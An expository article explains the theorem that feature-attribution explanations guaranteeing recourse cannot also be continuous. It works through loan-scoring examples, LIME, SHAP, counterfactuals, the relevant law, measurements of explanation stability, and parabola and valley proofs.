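# Why explanations that guarantee a way to change a decision cannot also be stable

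## Explanations of automated decisions and the wish to change them

Lenders, employers and public agencies use machine learning models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a social service. People who are turned down may want to know why, and often want even more to know how to change the decision. Research on explainable machine learning has produced many methods for explaining a single decision, most of which score the importance of each fact about the person. Research on algorithmic recourse studies what the person can do to get a different decision. A lender may want one explanation to serve both purposes, and may also want people in nearly the same position to get nearly the same explanation.

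### A score, a threshold and a weight for each feature

Take a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year and owes £5,000. The lender records her as a list of numbers, the feature vector x = (30, 5), with income and debt in thousands of pounds. The model is a function f that turns any such vector into a single number, the score, and the lender approves every application whose score reaches a threshold. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the threshold is zero and the score is

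f(x) = income − 2 × debt − 25.

The applicant scores 30 − 10 − 25 = −5, so the lender refuses her. Models in use are rarely this easy to understand. A neural network can have millions of interacting variables, and nobody can tell from them why an applicant was refused, so researchers have built methods that explain a trained model's individual decisions from the outside.

Many of these methods produce a feature attribution, a vector φ(x) with one weight for each feature of x. An attribution method is the rule that produces this vector for a given model at every possible x. When the input is an image, the features are pixels, and one can draw the attribution as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the important pixels. Four attribution methods matter most for what follows.

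LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, draws random variations of x, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations close to x. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. The lender's score is already linear, so a fit on income and debt themselves gives (1, −2), meaning that another thousand pounds of income adds one point and another thousand of debt subtracts two.

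SmoothGrad starts from the gradient, the vector of rates at which the score changes with each feature. In a deep network, the gradient can differ sharply between images that look identical to people. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) therefore proposed averaging the gradients at many copies of x, each with random noise added. The lender's formula has the same slopes everywhere, so SmoothGrad also gives (1, −2).

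*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces Integrated Gradients, which compares x with a second input, the baseline. For images, this could be a black picture. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to x and multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change along the line. The resulting weights add up exactly to the score at x minus the score at the baseline. With a baseline of no income and no debt, the applicant's attribution is (30, −10), which sums to 20, the difference between her score of −5 and the baseline's score of −25.

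SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied this rule to features. The calculation starts with the average prediction, which is the best guess about an applicant when nothing is known about her. It then reveals her features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected score. These changes can depend on the order in which the features are revealed, so SHAP averages them over all orders. If the average applicant earns £40,000 and owes £4,000, and income and debt are independent, the average score is 7 and her attribution is (−10, −2), meaning that her income accounts for 10 of the 12 points by which she falls short of the average and her debt for the other 2.

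The same model and applicant give three different vectors, all of them correct. The weights (1, −2) are slopes, (30, −10) compares her with someone who has no income and no debt, and the SHAP vector (−10, −2) compares her with the average applicant. Its negative income entry means that she earns less than average, not that she should earn less.

### Counterfactual explanations

Another way to explain a refusal is to describe a slightly different applicant who would have succeeded. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who is told that she was refused a loan because her income was £30,000, and that she would have got it with an income of £45,000. The paper defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a score was returned because certain variables had certain values, and that the score would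 have been different if those variables had other values and everything else stayed constant. Ideally, the explanation describes the "closest possible world", in which the values differ as little as possible from the real ones. Such an explanation doesn't require the lender to disclose how the model works inside or the applicant to understand it.

The applicant with an income of £30,000 and a £5,000 debt has several counterfactuals. She would be approved if she earned £35,000 with the same debt, or if she owed £2,500 with the same income. If we count a thousand pounds of income and a thousand pounds of debt as equally large steps and measure distance in a straight line, the nearest approved applicant is x′ = (31, 3), who earns £1,000 more and owes £2,000 less. But Wachter and colleagues thought that several different counterfactuals may often help more than the single closest one, since people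 can change some features more easily than others.

The difference between the applicant's counterfactual and her current features is x′ − x = (1, −2), which has one number for each feature. Each number's sign gives the direction in which to move that feature, its size gives the distance, and a zero would mean that she can leave the feature alone. An attribution only has to be a vector with one number per feature, so Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat counterfactual explanations as attributions that describe a change to x. Any theorem about all attribution methods therefore applies to both a list of weights and a description of another applicant, even though the two read very differently in a letter.

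The difference vector here points in the same direction as the slopes from LIME and SmoothGrad because the score is linear, and the shortest route to the threshold of a linear score always runs along the gradient. When the score is curved, the vector and the slopes can point in different directions.

### Recourse, and why people might be owed it

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering "actionable" features. Income and debt are actionable, but age is not. A doctorate is actionable in only one direction, since a person can earn one but can't give it back. The applicant has recourse if she can actually reach (31, 3) or another point that the lender would approve.

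Recourse in this sense depends on both the model and the person, and even a clear explanation of the decision does not guarantee it. Ustun and colleagues point out that people may lack recourse even under a simple, fully transparent linear model. The model may rely on features that nobody can change. The lender may set the threshold too strictly for some applicants to reach it by changing the features they control. Or the required change may be possible in principle but absurd, such as raising income from $50,000 to $1 million. For linear models, they built a tool that finds the easiest permissible change or proves that none exists. It can also list alternative changes, which they call a flipset. Their invented example for a refused borrower includes reducing credit cards from five to three and debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

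Ustun and colleagues base their case for recourse on autonomy and livelihood. A person without recourse will be refused for as long as the lender uses the model, and cannot influence a decision that shapes her life. They add that people see a lack of autonomy as a source of injustice in algorithmic decisions, and conclude that models used in lending, hiring, insurance and public services should provide recourse. Lenders have competing interests. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that a feature nobody can change may make predictions more accurate or harder to manipulate, and Wachter and colleagues list the fear that people will game the system among the reasons why firms resist disclosure. These interests matter in deciding how much recourse a model should offer, but the applicant still has an interest in hearing about whatever recourse she has.

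People also want explanations for reasons other than changing the outcome. Wachter and colleagues distinguish that aim from understanding why the decision was made and from finding grounds to contest it. The three aims can call for different explanations. If the lender's model also penalised youth, the applicant's age might be the main reason for her refusal and the age penalty her best ground for a complaint, but the only way she could change the decision this year would be to pay down her debt.

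### What the law asks of a lender

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender who refuses credit to give the consumer an adverse action notice listing the "principal reasons". Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, describe three purposes of these notices: to reveal that a protected characteristic influenced the decision, to reveal that the lender relied on wrong information, and to show the consumer how to get a better result in future. Lenders typically compute SHAP or LIME scores and list the highest-scoring features. A notice based on the applicant's SHAP scores would list her income first and her debt second, without giving amounts or indicating whether changing either would be enough. Cheon and colleagues found that such lists can include features that do not lead to a better outcome. Ustun and colleagues had earlier suggested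 that lenders include a flipset in the notice, so that the consumer would know exactly which changes would secure approval.

European law puts more emphasis on contesting the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues maintained that this did not amount to a legally binding right to explanation, but the Court of Justice held otherwise in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile telephone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as not creditworthy. The judges held that the GDPR gave her a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy that right, because neither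 is concise and intelligible enough. The judges said the national court "could" find counterfactual information sufficient, meaning an account of the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result. They did not require that she be shown a change she is able to make, and they described the main purpose of the information as enabling her to express her view and challenge the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also provides for a right to explanation in domains that the Act classes as high-risk.

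So neither legal system requires the lender to send the applicant a vector that leads to approval. A lender could still choose to send one, and for many applicants it would be the most useful part of the letter.

### One vector for each person

Suppose the lender chooses this and sends every refused applicant one attribution vector that points towards a change that would work for her. A second applicant earns £30,100 and also owes £5,000. Her case is practically the same as the first applicant's, so if her letter recommended something entirely different, both women would have reason to distrust the advice. Fokkema and colleagues motivate robustness by saying that similar people should get similar options for recourse. A small change in x should therefore not make φ(x) jump, which means that φ should be continuous.

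With the lender's linear formula, an explanation can both show a way to approval and be stable, because the direction (1, −2) raises every applicant's score and is the same for everybody. But many models are not linear, and on a curved score the way to approval may lie in one direction for one applicant and in the opposite direction for another. An attribution method gives each person one vector. Fokkema and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on how one measures what people want, there are continuous models, some as simple as a quadratic function, for which no such method can always show a way to the wanted outcome and also vary without jumps from person to person.

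## Two requirements: showing a change that works, and staying stable

The conflict that Fokkema and colleagues proved depends on what an explanation has to show and how much it may differ between people who are nearly alike. They made both requirements as weak as they reasonably could.

### What counts as success

A refused borrower wants approval, but an approved borrower may want a higher score to get a lower interest rate. The definition therefore allows for different goals by using a utility function u(x, y), the value to a person with features x of changing them to y. The change succeeds if this utility reaches a threshold τ.

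Fokkema and colleagues give several examples. For a person who only wants to be among the approved applicants, the utility is her new score, u(x, y) = f(y), and the threshold is zero. Someone who wants to raise her credit score by at least τ points has the utility

u(x, y) = f(y) − f(x),

so she has something to gain however good her score already is. If f is a probability, a person may want to increase it by a certain percentage. An applicant with a 40% chance of approval who wants to increase it by a quarter needs at least 50%, so her utility is the ratio f(y)/f(x) and her threshold is 1.25. To lower a probability, such as the estimated risk of default, one turns the ratio over. Cutting the risk by a quarter means that f(x)/f(y) must reach 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33.

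These utilities depend on a person's features only through the scores f(x) and f(y), and the theorem covers utilities of this kind. For a given person, two changes that lead to the same score have the same utility, even if one is more pleasant to make. The difficulty of changing a feature can therefore be represented only by limiting which changes the person can make.

### What a person can change

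The main limit is the reach δ, the greatest distance a person can move from x. For example, it can reflect that nobody doubles their income in a reasonable time. Fokkema and colleagues measure distance in a straight line for simplicity, but expect their results to hold for many other measures.

A constraint set C(x) adds limits other than distance. It contains the inputs that the person's circumstances permit, and it always contains x itself, because anyone can choose to change nothing. In the simplest case, C(x) is the whole space and only the reach limits her. C(x) can also contain only inputs that differ from x in at most k features, which suits a person who can work on only a few things at once. Or it can contain only inputs in certain fixed directions from x, so that a feature such as age can rise but never fall.

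The attainable set contains every input that respects both limits:

A(x) = { y : ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ and y ∈ C(x) },

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between x and y. The attainable inputs that also bring enough utility form the target set:

T(x) = { y ∈ A(x) : u(x, y) ≥ τ }.

The refused applicant from earlier is at x = (30, 5), and the nearest approved point, (31, 3), is about 2.24 away. If her reach is 2, her target set is empty and she has no recourse. If her reach is 3 and nothing else limits her, her target set is the approved part of the disc of radius 3 around her. It includes (31, 3) and also (30, 2.5), where she has the same income and half the debt. It doesn't include (35, 5), where she earns £5,000 more, because that point is 5 away.

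Now suppose she still has a reach of 3 but can change only one feature. The target set no longer includes (31, 3), which requires changing both, and shrinks to the points where she still earns £30,000 and owes between £2,000 and £2,500. If she can only raise her income, the target set is empty again.

### Pointing towards the target

An attribution method φ is recourse sensitive if, at every x where T(x) is not empty,

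φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y ∈ T(x).

In words, the vector has to point from x straight at some member of the target set.

This definition is very permissive. The length of the vector doesn't matter, because α can be any positive number. With a reach of 3 and no other limits, the applicant's letter could contain (1, −2), (10, −20) or (0.01, −0.02). Any other vector within about 42 degrees of (1, −2) also hits the target set, including (0, −1), which means only paying off debt. The vector (1, 0) misses because she can't raise her income far enough. If she can change only one feature, (0, −1) is the only direction that works, and (1, −2) fails even though her score rises fastest in that direction.

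If a person's target set is empty, no explanation could help them, so the method may return anything. A vector of zeros is acceptable for them, and also for people who already have enough utility at x. It is not acceptable for anyone who needs to move and can, because α(y − x) is zero only when y = x. The proof of the theorem uses this fact.

Recourse sensitivity alone can always be achieved. When T(x) is not empty, φ(x) can be y − x for any y in T(x), and when T(x) is empty, φ(x) can be zero. Fokkema and colleagues point out that a counterfactual explanation that gives the closest permissible input with enough utility also qualifies. If this input is within reach, it belongs to the target set and the difference vector points directly at it. If it is out of reach, so is every other input that would work, so the target set is empty and any vector is acceptable. This shows only that a suitable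 method exists, since finding the closest input may take a lot of computation when the model is large.

A direction without a distance is poor advice. An applicant who learns that she should earn an extra pound for every two pounds of debt she repays still doesn't know when she can stop. If the score is curved, she may even go too far, passing through the approved region and out the other side. A lender who wants to be helpful should therefore send amounts as well. But a weak requirement makes an impossibility result stronger. Any method that sends correct amounts within the applicant's reach also points in a workable direction, so it is recourse sensitive. If no method can be both recourse sensitive and stable for some model, then no stable method can give complete advice for that model either. However, knowing that a method is recourse sensitive is not enough to tell whether its advice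 is good enough to follow.

### Robustness as continuity

Fokkema and colleagues call an attribution method robust if φ is continuous, meaning that for any x and any tolerance, however small, all inputs close enough to x get explanations within that tolerance of φ(x). A jump breaks this condition. If everyone just below a certain income gets the vector (1, 0) and everyone just above it gets (−1, 0), the explanations on the two sides stay equally far apart no matter how close the incomes are.

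Robustness alone is even easier to achieve than recourse sensitivity. A method that gives everyone the same vector is continuous, whether or not the vector helps anyone.

Much of the research on unstable explanations uses a stricter standard. A method is Lipschitz continuous if there is a single number L such that

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. Continuity requires the difference between two explanations to vanish as two people become more alike. Lipschitz continuity also limits how fast the explanation can change along the way. The function √x, for instance, is continuous at zero but not Lipschitz continuous. Moving from 0 to 0.01 changes it by 0.1, which is ten times the step, and moving from 0 to 0.0001 changes it by 0.01, which is a hundred times the step. As the steps get smaller the multiple grows without limit, so no L is large enough.

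Some attribution methods do meet the stricter standard. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a continuous variant of LIME, are Lipschitz continuous. The constant L grows with the model's steepest gradient and shrinks with more noise. Lipschitz conditions remain common in newer work. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, adopt a local version as an axiom of reliable explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, also includes Lipschitz stability as an axiom.

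Fokkema and colleagues deliberately require only plain continuity. A method that isn't continuous can't be Lipschitz continuous, so their theorem rules out both. In practice, people would want more than continuity, because a continuous method can still change its advice so steeply that two applicants only £100 apart get opposite advice.

They couldn't find out which had happened by testing the method either. Running it at an income halfway between theirs would leave the same question about a smaller interval. Any finite number of results fits both a continuous curve and a curve with a jump. Fokkema and colleagues make this point about experiments on attribution methods in general. Establishing whether a method is continuous requires reasoning from its definition.

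Robustness here concerns small changes to a person's features while the model stays the same. It differs from robustness to retraining, which means that a recommended change still works after the lender updates the model, and from robustness to causal uncertainty, which means that the change still works if the lender has misjudged how altering one feature affects the others.

### Should explanations be stable?

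Stable explanations are fairer to people in similar positions, and they are also needed because business records are noisy, as Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*. A reported income may be off by a few per cent because of rounding, and a count of credit inquiries may not include the latest one. If the method is unstable, the advice an applicant gets could depend on how somebody rounded her salary.

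Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that explanations should be stable because an explanation is valid around a point only if it stays roughly constant there. People can also use a stable explanation in place of the complex model to predict what the model would do near that point. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, give the example of a doctor who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. If two scans look identical and the model classifies both as malignant, but the maps highlight different regions, the doctor has good reason to worry.

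One can argue against this that an explanation should change wherever the model's behaviour changes. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves make a version of this point. The gradient maps for the original and altered images each correctly measure the network's sensitivity at that image, so if the maps differ greatly, the cause is the network. On this view, a method that forced the maps to agree would hide a real difference in the network's sensitivity.

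Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. An engineer debugging a model probably wants to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise in an image. Someone who wants to understand the thing being modelled needs to see the aspects that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may need to be even more stable than the model.

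Other researchers account for this objection in their measurements. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, count two images as similar only if they are close to each other and the network also gives them similar scores for the predicted class. Otherwise, they argue, a test of the explanation method partly measures the weakness of the network. In one example, they added uniform random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to an image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise between −0.06 and 0.06, it misclassified 85%. *There is More to Attention* (2025) describes a stability measure, Local Surrogate Stability, that penalises a change in the explanation only if the model's behaviour has stayed the same.

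This is a fair criticism of many stability tests, but it is a weaker objection to requiring stable recourse. The theorem is about continuous models, which always give nearly the same score to people who are close enough together. Those people would still count as similar under the definition of Kiourti and colleagues, but the nearest point at which the model would approve them can differ.

A lender might approve loans of up to £10,000 and of £20,000 or more, and refuse everything in between. Its score for a loan is |a − 15| − 5, where a is the amount requested in thousands of pounds, and it approves scores of zero or more. One applicant asks for £14,900 and another for £15,100. Both score −4.9, but the closest approved loan is £10,000 for the first applicant and £20,000 for the second, so their counterfactual explanations point in opposite directions.

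The applicants' options barely change at £15,000, although the shortest route to approval does, so a defender of jumps could say that both letters are right. If each applicant can adjust the request by up to £6,000, both can get either the smaller loan or the larger one, and the two routes differ in length by only £200. Their target sets are almost the same. The explanation jumps because the lender has to choose one member of the set for each letter. Two people with practically the same choices can reasonably object when they receive opposite recommendations.

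### Measurements of unstable attributions

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured instability by searching around an input x for the neighbour x′ that makes the ratio

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

as large as possible. They restricted the search to a distance of 0.1, because there is no reason to expect similar explanations for inputs that are far apart. Each evaluation is expensive, so they used Bayesian optimisation, a search technique for such cases, with at most 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP. The resulting ratio is therefore a lower limit, since the search may have missed a worse neighbour.

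They compared seven attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on tabular data, handwritten digits and photographs. The features in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, are categories, so small continuous changes make little sense. For that dataset, they instead compared real cases from a test set of about 600.

With a linear classifier on artificial data, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations. With a small neural network on the same kind of data, their explanations varied considerably between some neighbouring points. Adding a little noise to an image of a digit hardly changed the network's probability for its class, but it changed the explanations, sometimes dramatically. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found an almost indistinguishable copy with a very different saliency map, although the class probabilities for the two images were 0.7308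 and 0.7307. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that most of the methods were not robust, and that methods that only query the model, such as LIME, were more prone to instability than those that use gradients. They used the ratios to compare methods and set no threshold for acceptable stability, because how much change is acceptable depends on the application.

Ghorbani and colleagues instead counted how many of the important pixels stayed important. They computed saliency maps for 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly, using plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference image. Then they shifted every pixel value randomly up or down by 8. The predicted class stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 for all three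 methods. Changes designed to disrupt the maps had a much larger effect than random ones, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to disrupt. One such change moved the focus of the map from a lorry to a cloud above it.

They also explained why this happens. Changing x by a small step s changes the gradient by approximately H·s, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the score's second derivatives. H is zero for a linear model but not for a curved one, and when there are many features, tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the gradient. This fits their finding that maps were more stable for CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images. For the same reason, one shouldn't expect the same numbers for a loan application with twenty features.

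The smoothness of the model matters for SHAP too. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) bounds how quickly SHAP values can change between nearby inputs, in proportion to the model's Lipschitz constant. A lender could therefore get steadier SHAP values by using a smoother model.

More recent measurements cover the kind of data that lenders use. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) compares LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT on the same neural network. On a bank dataset and on HELOC, a home equity credit dataset, LIME and SHAP had average robustness scores far below DeepLIFT's and below 0.50, the level under which the paper classes a method as highly unstable. The paper therefore leaves both out of its main analysis.

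Văduva and colleagues tried to imitate ordinary errors in records by adding noise in proportion to each value. Their stability index runs from 1, when the explanation doesn't change, to 0, when it changes by at least as much as its own size. Changes in the most important features count most. They applied the index to tree-based models of customer churn, credit risk and staff turnover. Stability depended on the model's complexity and on whether they had balanced the training data by adding artificial examples of the rarer outcome.

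Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested three explanation methods on 32 datasets: LIME, a version of SHAP that works with any model, and Feature Ablation, which removes or replaces one feature at a time. They made 20 slightly altered copies of each input and recorded the average and largest change in the explanation. They also measured how faithful and how complex the explanations were. Explanation quality did not consistently follow model accuracy. It seemed to depend mainly on the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features, so a lender can't assume that an accurate model will have stable explanations.

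Some of LIME's instability comes from random sampling rather than differences between people. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) notes that LIME generates new random variations each time it runs, so the same applicant can get different explanations from two runs. Drawing more variations or reusing the same random numbers would reduce this problem, but neither would help with a method that has to switch from one recommendation to another.

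According to Fokkema and colleagues, Integrated Gradients is continuous by design, so the experiments that found it unstable must have measured steep changes rather than jumps. Together with the proof for SmoothGrad, this shows that methods without jumps already exist. But testing existing methods can't show whether a method not yet invented could avoid jumps and also point every person who has recourse towards a change that works.

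## The impossibility theorem and its proof

Fokkema and colleagues proved that for some continuous models, no explanation method can both guarantee a way to change the decision and be stable. Van Erven told Starreveld (2025, *De wiskundige fundering voor uitlegbare kunstmatige intelligentie*) that people had long been looking for a method with both properties. He pointed out that mathematics lets one reason about all possible methods, even though there are infinitely many.

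The proof uses only the directions in which each person can succeed and the fact that a quantity that varies continuously must pass through zero to get from negative to positive. It therefore doesn't depend on how a method computes its vectors.

### A parabola on which every method fails

The simplest case has one feature x and the score f(x) = x². Suppose everyone wants to raise their score by at least τ = 1 and can change x by at most δ = 2. With one feature, an attribution is a single number. A person reads a negative attribution as advice to lower x and a positive one as advice to raise it. An attribution of zero gives no direction, so it doesn't help anyone who needs to change x and can do so.

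A person at x = 1 has a score of 1 and wants 2. She can get it by moving right to about 1.41. The nearest point on the left with a score of 2 is about −1.41, which is 2.41 away and out of her reach, so her attribution has to be positive. By symmetry, the attribution for a person at −1 has to be negative. A person at 0.5 needs a score of 1.25, which she can get at about 1.12 or −1.12. Both points are less than 2 away, so her attribution can have either sign.

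In general, moving left by the full 2 changes the score by

(x − 2)² − x² = 4 − 4x,

which is at least 1 when x is 0.75 or less. A shorter move to the left can't succeed where the full one fails, because the parabola has no peak in between. Moving right by 2 changes the score by 4 + 4x, which is at least 1 when x is −0.75 or more. Fokkema and colleagues write L for the set of points with recourse to the left and R for the set of points with recourse to the right, so here

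L = { x : x ≤ 0.75 } and R = { x : x ≥ −0.75 }.

For other goals and reaches, the two sets overlap between −(δ² − τ)/2δ and (δ² − τ)/2δ, provided that δ is at least √τ.

Every point on the line belongs to L, to R or to both, so everyone has recourse and nobody's attribution may be zero. *The Limits of Explainable Machine Learning* (van Erven, 2022) summarises the argument by noting that the attribution must be negative where only L applies, positive where only R applies, and nonzero where both do. If a recourse sensitive method were continuous, its attribution would be negative at −1 and positive at 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it would be zero at some point between them. But the person at that point has recourse too, so the method would not be recourse sensitive.

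A method that jumps can give everyone advice that works, for example by assigning −1 to everyone below zero and 1 to everyone else. Its designer can put the jump anywhere between −0.75 and 0.75 but can't remove it.

Some jumps are easier to repair than the one on the parabola. Van Erven illustrates instability with two loan applicants, whose incomes are €35,000 and €35,001. The first hears that an income of €40,000 would bring approval, and the second hears €45,000. Recourse sensitivity doesn't restrict the length of a vector, so a designer could smooth out this jump by telling both applicants simply to earn more. Changing the lengths can't remove the conflict on the parabola, because that conflict is about direction.

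### The conditions of Theorem 4

The general result is Theorem 4 in the journal version of the paper (an earlier version numbers it 3). It holds for any reach δ greater than zero and any threshold τ, under four conditions:

- The constraint set C(x) has one of the three forms described earlier: no limits, at most k changed features, or fixed directions only.
- The utility depends on x and y only through their scores, so that u(x, y) = ũ(f(x), f(y)) for some function ũ.
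- There are two scores z₁ and z₂ for which ũ(z₁, z₂) ≥ τ and ũ(z₁, z₁) < τ.
- The domain, which is the set of all possible inputs, contains a line segment longer than δ, and C(x) lets everyone on the segment move to any other point on it.

Then there is a continuous function f on the domain for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

In their proof, Fokkema and colleagues can choose the model but not what people want. They therefore need the condition on the utility, which excludes preferences between routes to the same score. If the utility depends only on scores, they can control it by choosing the scores.

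This condition is probably stricter than necessary, and they also think the conditions could be relaxed. If everyone on the parabola who can succeed in both directions refuses to move right, R loses the whole overlap, but people beyond 0.75 can still succeed only by moving right, and everyone still has a way to succeed. A continuous attribution must still pass through zero. The argument only needs an unbroken line of people who all have recourse, including one who can succeed only by moving left and another only by moving right.

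A person with score z₁ is not yet satisfied, but would be if her score became z₂. Without such a pair of scores, no change in score could satisfy anyone who wasn't already satisfied. The goals described earlier all meet this condition. For approval at a threshold of zero, the scores can be −1 and 1. For an applicant who wants to increase a 40% chance of approval by a quarter, to 50%, they can be 0.4 and 0.5.

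The theorem guarantees a conflict when the domain contains a line segment along which people can move both ways. Without these conditions, the conflict can disappear. If every feature is the answer to a yes-or-no question, the possible inputs are isolated points and the domain contains no segment. Every explanation method is then continuous, because no two different people can be arbitrarily close. If applicants can change only their years of work experience, which never go down, they can move only one way. The lender can then avoid the conflict by telling every refused applicant to get more experience.

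The conclusion is stronger because f is continuous, so a lender can't attribute jumps in the explanations to jumps in the model. Van Erven's slides therefore require explanations to be continuous only when the model is.

All the theorem's conditions hold automatically when people want approval and are limited only by their reach. For this case, Fokkema and colleagues show in Corollary 5 that, whatever the reach, there is a continuous model for which no explanation method can both guarantee a way to change the decision and be stable.

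### A valley for every reach

The proof with the parabola doesn't cover every utility. If people want a score of at least zero, for example, everyone on the parabola already has it. And if the score is a probability, it can't exceed 1. Fokkema and colleagues therefore built a function whose values stay between z₁ and z₂. Its graph is a valley with a flat floor. The score is z₁ up to a distance of 3δ/4 from the centre, rises in a straight line until 7δ/8, and stays at z₂ from there on.

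With a reach of δ = 8, the slopes begin at 6 and end at 7. If z₂ is the higher score, the function is

- f(x) = z₁ when |x| is less than 6,
- f(x) = z₁ + (z₂ − z₁)(|x| − 6) when |x| is between 6 and 7,
- f(x) = z₂ when |x| is greater than 7.

A person at x = 3 can leave the valley on the right, where the high ground begins 4 away. If she moves the full 8 to the left, she reaches −5, which is still on the floor, and her score stays at z₁ the whole way. A person at 0.5 can leave on either side, since moving 8 to the left takes him to −7.5. Applying the same reasoning to every point on the floor gives the following picture.

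| Position x | Moving left | Moving right |
|---|---|---|
| −6 to −2 | works | fails |
| between −2 and −1 | works | depends on the utility |
| −1 to 1 | works | works |
| between 1 and 2 | depends on the utility | works |
| 2 to 6 | fails | works |

In the uncertain strips, the longest possible move in the less favourable direction ends on the opposite slope. With z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 1, a person at 1.3 who moves left by 8 ends at −6.7 with a score of 0.4. That is enough for approval at a threshold of zero, but not to raise her score by 2. The proof works in both cases because it only needs people in these strips to have at least one move that achieves their goal.

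The contradiction is the same as on the parabola. The attribution must be negative from −6 to −2 and positive from 2 to 6, so a continuous attribution would have to be zero somewhere between −2 and 2. But everyone on that floor has recourse, and an attribution of zero gives them no direction to move in.

The failure occurs entirely between −8 and 8. Fokkema and colleagues note that because the failure is local, a model can behave well everywhere else and still make it impossible to combine the two properties.

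The earlier lender, who refuses loans between £10,000 and £20,000, also has a valley in its scores, although the floor isn't flat. Suppose applicants can change their requests by up to £6,000. Refused applicants who asked for less than £14,000 can then succeed only by asking for less, and those who asked for more than £16,000 only by asking for more. Between those amounts, either change works. As the requested amount rises, the advice in the lender's letters must therefore switch from "less" to "more" somewhere between £14,000 and £16,000, or a letter must tell some applicant to do nothing.

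### From one feature to many

With two features, a vector can turn gradually from left to up to right without shrinking to zero, whereas a single number must pass through zero to change sign gradually. If moving up also helped people, the method could give everyone in the valley a helpful direction, with no jump between one side and the other.

Fokkema and colleagues prevent this by making the score constant in all other directions. Suppose the score forms a valley as income changes, and debt has no effect on it. On a map with income from left to right and debt from bottom to top, the valley is a trench running from bottom to top. If a person on its floor changes only her debt, she stays on the floor and keeps the score z₁, which doesn't satisfy her. Every point in her target set must therefore have a different income from hers, so the income entry of her attribution can't be zero.

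Changing both features doesn't extend her reach either. A straight move of length 8 changes her income by at most 8, however much her debt changes, so if she can't get out on the left by changing income alone, she can't do it with a diagonal move. As in the one-dimensional problem, the income entry of the attribution has to be negative on one side of the trench and positive on the other, and it may never be zero in between.

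The line segment can also run diagonally through the domain. In that case, Fokkema and colleagues shift and rotate the space until the segment lies along one axis with its midpoint at the origin, apply the valley function, and then undo the shift and rotation. These movements don't change any distances, so everyone's reach stays the same. The score of any input x is the valley function's value at v · (x − m), where m is the segment's midpoint and v is a vector of length 1 along the segment. This product measures how far x lies from m in the direction of v.

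The printed proof needs a small repair. With a reach of 8, a valley whose high ground starts at 7 on both sides takes up a segment of at least 14, but Theorem 4 covers any segment longer than 8. A narrower valley fixes this. If the slopes on both sides begin 4.1 from the centre and end at 4.2, a person at 4 can get out on the right, but moving left by 8 takes her only to −4, which is still on the floor. A person at the centre can get out either way. This valley fits into a segment of length 8.4, and moving the slopes closer to 4 lets it fit into any segment longer than 8.

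### Some model defeats every method

Theorem 4 shows that for each reach and utility, there is a model whose explanations cannot both guarantee a way to change the decision and be stable. A particular lender's model may not have this problem, and the linear formula from the beginning doesn't.

How often the conflict occurs is a separate question. Fokkema and colleagues point out that on a line it arises for any function whose sets L and R partly overlap. They expect to find problematic cases in most kinds of model that people use, including linear models with an added quadratic feature, decision trees and neural networks. This is convincing as a claim about what these models can represent. A neural network with one hidden layer can reproduce the valley exactly with only four units of the most common type, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

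A curved feature is harmless if people have another way to succeed, so a typical trained model may not have the problem. Take the score f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂, with the same goal of gaining 1 point and the same reach of 2. Along the first feature it is the parabola again, but the constant vector (0, 1), which raises the second feature by 1, works for everyone and never jumps. Models with many features that people can change may offer many such alternatives, but Theorem 4 gives no estimate of how many models do.

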